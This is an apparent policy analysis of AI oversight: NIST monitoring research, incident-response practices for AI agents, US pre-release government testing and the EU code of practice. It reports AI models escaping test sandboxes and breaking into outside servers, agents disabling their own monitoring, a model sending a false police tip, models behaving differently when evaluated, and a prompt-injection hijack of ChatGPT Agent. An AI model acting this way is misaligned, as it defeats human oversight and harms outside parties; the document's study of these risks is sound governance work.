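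Some of what NIST wanted developers to measure before release only becomes visible in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Testers usually work in a controlled setting that leaves out much of what real users do. A model may also give different responses to the same input. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they aren't being tested.

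Too little practice was settled for CAISI to write a guideline, so it collected problems. It held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 experts from companies and universities attended, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The companies included developers, deployers, cloud providers and evaluators. Meanwhile, CAISI's staff reviewed the literature, beginning with 23 papers and following citations until they had 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

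From this material Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring. The table gives the question behind each, with an illustration from the clinic.

| Category | What monitoring should find out | An example for the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Whether it still enters the right date after the developer updates the model |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent across the infrastructure | Whether it answers on Monday morning, when most patients write |
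| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality | Whether patients realise that they are writing to software |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attacks and misuse | Whether a message can trick it into revealing another patient's appointments |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows the relevant rules | Whether it handles health records lawfully |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Whether patients who write poorly wait longer at every clinic that uses it |

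No single company can answer all these questions. Suppose the assistant begins to offer appointments on public holidays. The supplier hears the complaints and can see the calendar, but it may not know that the developer recently changed the model. The developer knows about the change and can see the assistant's replies if it runs the model on its own servers. But an offer of a Monday appointment looks normal to someone who doesn't know the clinic is closed that day. If the same change has caused faults in twenty other products, each supplier may think its own fault is isolated.

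Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect several kinds of monitoring. They also mention the difficulty of keeping logs when a system runs across infrastructure in many places. The problem is worse with AI agents, which act by themselves to pursue a goal. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, a vendor that hosts an agent holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of the systems on which the agent acted. An investigator needs both, but the vendor's record may reveal how its product works and the customer's logs may contain patients' names, so neither side can simply hand everything over.

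The report leaves open who should do the monitoring, how often, and how much of the work can reasonably fall to users. Its evidence would not support firm answers, because it consists of what workshop participants and authors chose to mention, and a problem that many people raised may not be the one that does the most harm. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance, including on how to study systems in the field and how to monitor incidents.

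The report appeared in March 2026, ten months after the last workshop. By then four of its eight authors had left NIST. Schuett and colleagues argue that governments should build the expertise to judge companies' practices, and turnover like this makes that harder.

### Practices for incidents that AI agents cause

NIST's work on incidents began when the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that standards and plans for incident response would cover AI. NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. It lists speakers from Google, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, and the head of the AI Incident Database, which records AI failures. Amazon's speaker, Robert Saul, warned in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their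 incident plans. A panel on responsibility for AI agents included a representative of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's own first ideas and divided incidents into two categories. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. The second covers harm that an AI system causes because someone misuses it or it malfunctions. NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance for the first category and write new recommendations for the second.

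The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry association whose members scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing safety information with other companies from reporting incidents to the state. Companies use the Forum's channels to share information continuously about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's restrictions); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An incident report is a formal notice that a company sends to a public authority within a fixed time after something has gone wrong. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

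The Forum warned governments not to design these exchanges so that sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. This is a fair point, because if an engineer's warning to a competitor also counted as an admission to a regulator, the company's lawyers would want to approve every warning, and fewer would go out in time. But separating sharing from reporting also keeps the information among companies and those they choose to trust. The supplier of the booking assistant will presumably learn of a new jailbreak only if the model's developer tells it. The FMF slides also advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

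In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole confidential information. The incident prompted the industry debate described in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that the four companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. It puts the true number of incidents above 80, but that is the writer's own tally, and his company sells security services.

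On 16 October, NIST published its response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American computer networks. The document contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The first seven cover limiting what agents can reach, monitoring them, stopping them when necessary, preserving evidence and restarting only after checks. The last three cover whom to tell.

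The Accord, which the companies had signed 17 days earlier, doesn't name a standard for their auditors, and the practices partly fill this gap. The agencies recommend that independent external auditors assess a company's methods for controlling agents, monitoring them and detecting incidents. They also recommend that a training run or evaluation start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. An auditor could use the practices to look for controls that a company had missed, although the Accord doesn't oblige the company to allow this.

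#### What counts as an incident

The agencies call the new type of event an "SI control incident". It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises a rule, control or security measure. The measure may be implicit, but the operator must have imposed it to define the agent's task or maintain human oversight. For example, it is a control incident if a developer tells an agent to attack a practice server and the agent attacks a real company's server instead. An unauthorised payment, or an unauthorised message to an outsider, also counts if it is significant enough.

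A cybersecurity incident targets an information system, while a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network.

The definition differs from NIST's ideas in May, when Raunak and Cihon defined incidents of misuse and malfunction by the harm they caused. A control incident need not harm or even affect anyone outside the company, so an agent that disables its own monitoring and does nothing else can still cause one. A company that counted only harm would learn about a weak control only after it had led to harm. The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

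The agencies left the measurement of severity for future work, and for now each organisation is to set its own criteria and scores. One company could therefore rate an event as minor while another rates the same event as serious, and differences between their records would reflect their scoring more than their agents' behaviour.

The definition also leaves out actions that an attacker induces. If an agent obeys an instruction that someone hid in a web page, an attack called prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The TechRadar article calls this a blind spot. The boundary is reasonable for developers, because an agent that ignores its limits unprompted has a different fault from one that an outsider has fooled, but it excludes what may be the greater danger for deployers. The booking assistant reads messages from strangers all day, and one of them could contain an instruction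 to cancel all the other appointments. NIST had put such attacks in its first category in May. It now plans to cover them in a revision of its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

#### Who should be told

After a control incident, a company should first coordinate with the affected parties. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these include third parties whose systems an agent exploited to reach another target. The company should give their response teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did, because their own logs may record the intrusion but not the agent's goal or where else it went.

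The company must also make any reports to the government that the law already requires, such as those on cybersecurity incidents. The agencies ask it to voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre further information about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a report that described only the break-in would read like one about a human hacker.

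The last recipient is the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the company should inform the public where appropriate and as early as feasible. Under that wording, a company could reasonably claim that almost any date was the earliest feasible one. A Senate bill would be stricter, requiring large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

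The summer's incidents show why timing matters. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had committed in May. In a third case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic said the tip went undetected for 72 days. A reporting deadline would not have helped there, because Anthropic had not noticed the tip. When a company does know about an incident, it could send a short notice within days and a full explanation later, which would easily address the Forum's worry about hasty analysis.

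Near-misses are harder for outsiders to learn about. An outside victim may discover a break-in, but usually only the developer knows that an agent almost escaped. The developer gains little by reporting this, and the agencies have no power to check.

### Openness, speed and the lack of compulsion

The incident practices came out three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which shows how fast NIST can work. The agencies can replace version 1.0 whenever they learn of better practices.

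The speed seems to have made the process less open. Anyone could comment on both drafts of the misuse guidelines, but there appears to have been no public draft of the incident practices. ExecutiveGov reports that feedback on those came from Task Group 8 of NIST's consortium, which works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so the commenters were largely the organisations whose conduct the practices address. The victims of the summer's incidents were in a weaker position. Under the practices, developers should notify victims, but there is no advice for the victims themselves, which is the main complaint in the TechRadar article.

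NIST's report on the May workshop might have let outsiders compare what participants wanted with what the agencies wrote, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced it only on 2 November, 17 days after the practices appeared. Its road map lists a document on agents' unintended actions during training and evaluation as still to come.

Still, the text seems to go beyond what developers already did. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone. They also want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. A regulator controlled by the industry would probably have endorsed the existing practice. But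 companies have less reason to fight guidance they are free to ignore, so demanding voluntary guidance is weaker evidence of independence from the industry than a demanding rule would be.

Two days before the practices appeared, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). NIST cannot make them mandatory, and it doesn't know how many companies follow its practices unless they tell it. The voluntary reports on control incidents could eventually provide some evidence of whether the practices work, but a rise in reports might mean either that there were more incidents or that companies had become more willing to report them.

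The October practices mention deployers mainly in a statement that the text "may also apply" to them. NIST's next steps may serve deployers better. NIST wants to form a community of interest on incident management and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### How voluntary guidance can become a legal yardstick

A company can make a voluntary practice binding on itself by signing a contract. A hospital that buys an AI agent could require the vendor to follow the October practices and to report any control incident within a week. If the vendor failed to report one, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, even though NIST calls the practices voluntary. Participants in the May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such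 terms would also help with the monitoring problem, because they could specify in advance who must hand over which logs.

A court may use the same text even if there is no contract. In a negligence case, the injured party must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to judge what a reasonable company would have done. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into the software supplier's servers during a test and deletes the clinic's bookings. The supplier's lawyer could ask whether the developer had limited the agent's access to the internet and whether a senior manager had accepted the risk. If neither had happened, the October practices would count against the developer, since federal agencies had published them with feedback from the industry. But they would not decide the case. The developer could show that its other precautions were just as good, and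 a company that followed every practice could still have been careless in some other way.

The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will probably become the benchmark for reasonable design and deployment, and that the new definitions will shape contracts, insurers' questionnaires and the documents that parties demand in lawsuits. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* makes a similar prediction about the Cyber AI Profile. These are lawyers' predictions, and one of the National Law Review's authors contributes to NIST's consortium. The agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance. No court is known to have judged an AI company by them, but the text is less than two months old.

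Legislators can give NIST's guidance legal weight more directly. Under an AI law Texas passed in 2025, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review may have a defence if it otherwise substantially follows NIST's risk management profile for generative AI. Following the profile is voluntary, but a company that doesn't could lose this defence.

The prospect of lawsuits may also make companies less willing to follow the practices. The agencies want companies to preserve detailed records, investigate candidly and share transcripts with victims, all of which could help someone who sues. The National Law Review article therefore advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the results confidential. A company that takes this advice may share less about its near-misses than the agencies hope.

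The misuse guidelines would be a weaker standard for judging a developer than the October practices. A plaintiff could cite them to show what experts recommended in January 2025, but the developer could reply that they were a draft on which NIST was still seeking comments.

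## Government testing of models before release in the United States

In its misuse guidelines, NIST asks developers to test their own models but acknowledges that they may lack knowledge that governments guard closely. Under a testing agreement, a developer gives the government access to a model, often before release, and officials with that knowledge test it.

### How a testing agreement works

CAISI, NIST's centre for frontier AI, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

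According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give government testers versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. A model with its safeguards in place would normally refuse to help attack a power station, so testers couldn't learn from its refusal whether it was able to help. Without the safeguards, they can measure that ability directly. They need a separate test of the version customers will use to find out how well its safeguards work.

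CAISI tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where an evaluator could compare a model's advice on a pathogen with information the government would never send to a company. CAISI can also test a model after its release, when users may have found new ways to exploit it.

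CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides whether to change anything. The testing also has some commercial value for the developer. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

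The public learns little about these tests. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that officials did not name the models or say what they had changed in the renegotiated agreements. OpenAI did confirm that it had submitted GPT-5.5 before release. The total doesn't show how many of the tests took place before release, how long the testers had, or whether any developer delayed a model or added a safeguard because of the results.

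### Two tests with public results

In December 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. In one test, the US institute gave the model 40 publicly available hacking exercises, in which it had to find hidden text by, for example, breaking into a practice system or cracking a code. The model solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model tested. The comparison is useful, but because the exercises were public, models may have seen them or their solutions in training data. The institutes also cautioned that their time and resources were limited. They did not report any changes that OpenAI made in response.

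A later test, of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, did lead to a repair. The product operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. By OpenAI's account, they found two new security flaws and combined them with prompt injection in an attack that hijacked the agent about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

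This is better evidence that testing has an effect than the number of evaluations is, because outsiders found a specific fault and the company fixed it. The fault was partly in the software around the model, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed it.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on companies' consent, since no British law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, but it publishes more than the American centre. It has released evaluations of individual models, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested over two years. It withholds some details for security reasons, but its record suggests that testers can publish a good deal without losing access to models. It also has a larger budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million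 a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The centre lacks stable leadership. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days in April. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

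Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened a finding.

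OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might do this because it finds the tests useful, or because it prefers a friendly tester to a regulator.

### How the White House came to order its own review

When CAISI announced its May agreements, the White House was considering stronger measures. In April Anthropic had revealed Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to the model instead of releasing it to the public, and on 2 June it announced that it would expand access to about 200.

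An early draft of an executive order would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The May draft made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing when it abruptly postponed the event in late May, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

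The order President Trump signed on 2 June set a maximum of 30 days. Mondaq describes this limit as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The change also brought the limit most of the way to what the companies wanted, although that doesn't prove their lobbying caused it. The other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, to the officials the agencies must consult.

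### What the order set up

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and includes a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

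The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model scored. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If they leaked, companies could train models on them, even by accident, and attackers would learn which techniques most concern the NSA. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, because without it a developer planning a release cannot tell whether its model will be covered.

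The benchmark also covers less than CAISI's tests do. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure among the order's main aims. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray overlooks CAISI's agreements of a month earlier when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. It is still unclear how the two systems fit together, and a developer might have to provide the same model to both.

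A developer that thinks its next model may reach the threshold can ask the government for a decision while the model is still in development. If the NSA designates the model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that receive a model early. The framework must include protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might steal or misuse the model.

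Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the review period lasts at most 30 days and comes before the limited release to partners. The developer does not have to wait for the testers to finish. News reports often described this instead as a review 30 days before the later public release.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. The government adopted the practice of releasing models in stages, which Anthropic had already used for Mythos, and gave itself a role in choosing who benefits from it.

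Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials cannot use the order to block a release. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A hospital refused early access, or a developer whose secrets leaked from an agency, would need a contract or some other law to sue under.

Even if the government could block releases, it would be hard to decide when to do so from this benchmark alone. The benchmark measures how well a model can attack computer systems, so a high score is a reason to give defenders a head start. It doesn't show whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for public release.

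### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

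Trump had told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but it is unclear how much the developers contributed. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that company representatives would be able to review a draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The meeting took place on 4 August, a day after the official had called the framework final. If the text was already final, the meeting served more to brief the companies than to consult them.

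OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta reportedly attended the preview (The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*). Smaller and open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from unnamed sources. The review applies only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

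The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a partisan account that relays reporting by Axios, adds that models under review will sit in secure environments and that the developer's own employees will have only limited use of them during the 30 days. If the limit on employees is real, taking part would hinder developers' work, because they use new models in their own research and programming. The limit would also go beyond the order's text. But it would reduce the chance that a dangerous model causes harm inside the company before officials have looked at it.

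The Standard suggests that the exemption for open models is meant to keep the United States competitive with China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release open models. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because developers cannot recall published weights, which makes testing before release more important for open models than for closed ones. The administration could fairly reply that an American review would not cover Chinese models, and that delaying only American models might push users towards Chinese ones. But this reply addresses competition rather than safety, and it would be much less convincing if an open American model became as good at hacking as Mythos.

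No public list shows which companies have formally joined the framework or which models have gone through it. Attending the August meeting did not commit anyone to taking part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework has changed any release.

### Expertise without a licence

Supporters of these arrangements say the government learns about dangerous capabilities early and, in exchange, companies get help from specialists they could not hire, while nobody needs a licence to release a model. The absence of a licence requirement fits Schuett and colleagues' argument that officials cannot yet specify in detail what makes a frontier model safe. A licensing office would have to decide whether each model is safe, and might delay harmless ones or approve dangerous ones.

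A developer can decline testing, or can release a model despite worrying results. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the June order gives the testers power to block a release. The companies most willing to submit their models may also be the ones that need testing least.

Others doubt that the review is really voluntary. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether it is voluntary as an open question in late July. Mondaq warns that participation may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

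Recent events support the warning. In June the administration imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, because it feared that foreign adversaries would use it to attack American companies and infrastructure. It also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE. Developers will probably remember both actions when deciding whether to lend their next model to the NSA.

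The two objections are compatible. The framework itself cannot stop a release, but the government can use other powers to make one difficult, without first publishing a standard. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the United States still lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models. In his view, a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. A statute could help those companies as well as the public by setting time limits for the review and letting developers appeal.

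The choice of trusted partners also raises a worry about favouritism. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, said that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. In March the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. Officials are not known to have used early access to reward or punish anyone, but without criteria or a public list of partners this would be hard to detect.

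In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, Stan reports. The argument is plausible for a new developer of closed models, which would have to plan its releases around rules that its larger rivals have read and it has not. It is less convincing for developers of open models if the exemption is as broad as reported.

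The White House could grant their request more easily than its silence suggests. The June order requires a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret, so the administration could publish the procedure, the protections for developers and the criteria for choosing partners without revealing any test questions.

The arrangements may change. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from its creation in October 2026 to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations would therefore be due in early 2027.

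### What deployers get

Deployers benefit mainly from early access. A bank that becomes a trusted partner could use a covered frontier model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have an equally capable model. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

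These organisations are the least likely to win a place by lobbying for it. Mondaq advises infrastructure operators and other companies that deploy models to approach the responsible agencies early, to improve their chances of being selected as partners. A large bank has staff who can do this, but a rural hospital may have nobody who could even run the model. Early access will therefore help the hospital only if somebody also finds and fixes the flaws.

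The order's cybersecurity clearinghouse may therefore matter more to small deployers. Trump told the Treasury to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators who volunteer. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The supplier of the clinic's booking assistant could benefit from a patch without using a frontier model. But the clearinghouse needs companies to report flaws. Mondaq notes that their protection from liability depends partly on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which Congress has repeatedly let lapse before renewing it temporarily.

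The order gives deployers no right to the test results. CAISI's agreements are with developers, and the NSA's benchmark is classified. A deployer who saw the results would learn only part of what it needs to know. A score for hacking ability, measured without safeguards, wouldn't show the clinic's supplier whether a patient's message could trick its assistant into cancelling other people's appointments. CAISI's examination of ChatGPT Agent was closer to the test the supplier needs because it covered a finished product, but that product was OpenAI's own, and no equivalent service exists for a small firm that builds on somebody else's model.

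The supplier can ask its developer what the government found and write a duty to disclose it into the contract. That might work for an ordinary CAISI evaluation, if the agreement allows the developer to talk about it, but not for classified results, which the developer may never have seen and could not lawfully share if it had.

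## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

Testing by the American government is voluntary for developers, but EU law requires them to assess the risks of their most capable models. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on "providers", the companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Providers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risk posed by the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

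The Act does not explain how thorough an evaluation must be or who should run it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that kind of detail. A company may follow the code or show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these stricter duties, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's longest part. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and ask the European Commission to raise it or add other criteria.

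### How the code was written

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing systemic risk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing it by technical means, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on managing it inside a company. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, which advised governments to begin with principles, and he now helped make those principles more specific.

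Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's guide, dates the three earlier drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each draft, the chairs collected comments and revised the text. For the last round, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for model providers. The chairs finished the code on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May but three weeks before the duties took effect.

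The treatment of discrimination shows how the text changed. The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, every signatory had to assess only four risks, and discrimination had moved to a second list of risks for companies to consider. The final code keeps the same four compulsory risks. For all other risks, including those to fundamental rights, the company must list candidates and decide which are systemic. A developer whose model marks down job applicants with foreign names therefore has to consider the problem but may conclude that the risk is not systemic and stop there, whereas it must always assess the risk that its model could help someone make a pathogen.

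Both sides of this dispute could cite the Act. It defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so discrimination may not qualify, because much weaker models also discriminate. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Commission still lists threats to those rights among the risks that providers must address. Birhane and colleagues' complaint that the code grew weaker with each draft is fair for this requirement. But the drafts do not attribute changes to particular participants, so comparing them cannot show that companies were responsible.

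#### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, alleged in spring 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafting and used it to weaken the code. Providers met the chairs in separate workshops. Most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings, where few of them could speak.

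The Commission announced the workshops in 2024, when it invited people to take part, and nobody disputes that they took place. It said it was holding them because providers would be the code's main addressees, and it promised to make minutes available to the other participants. That is a good reason to consult providers, since only a developer can tell the chairs that a proposed test would take four months or reveal nothing. But it doesn't explain why a copyright holder or a specialist in discrimination should have had less opportunity to reply. Minutes let outsiders see what a company argued, but only after the discussion is over.

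It is harder to establish whether the unequal access distorted the text. According to CSET, the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, and Meta refused to sign the code because it found it too demanding. Both points suggest that companies did not simply get what they wanted, but the code could still be weaker than it would have been with equal access.

### The three chapters and what downstream providers receive

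The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. (A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content.) The copyright chapter describes a policy that a provider can adopt. Among other things, the provider should respect machine-readable instructions not to crawl a site, avoid sites known for piracy, reduce the chance that the model reproduces protected works, and give copyright holders a way to complain.

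The transparency chapter consists mainly of a form on which the provider records facts about its model. It does not apply to free and open-source models unless they carry systemic risk. Some of the entries are for downstream providers, such as the clinic's software supplier, and others only for public authorities. The Act itself makes the same division:

| | Downstream providers | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
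| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes | Yes |
| Format and maximum length of inputs and outputs | Yes | Format only |
| Technical means of building the model into a product | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Type, origin and preparation | More detail, including how the provider obtained and selected the data |
| Design choices, computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes |
| Results of safety evaluations | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

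Providers must give the information in the first column to every company that builds on the model. They must also give the documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, when it asks. According to Mondaq, the request must state a legal basis and a purpose.

The supplier of the clinic's booking assistant would learn from this documentation how long a conversation the model can handle and whether the developer forbids medical uses, but not how often the model followed malicious instructions in the developer's tests. The supplier could argue for more, because the Act requires the documentation to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories to the code agree to answer requests for the further information this requires, normally within 14 days. A developer that knows its model often confuses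 dates would find it hard to argue that a company building a booking assistant doesn't need that information.

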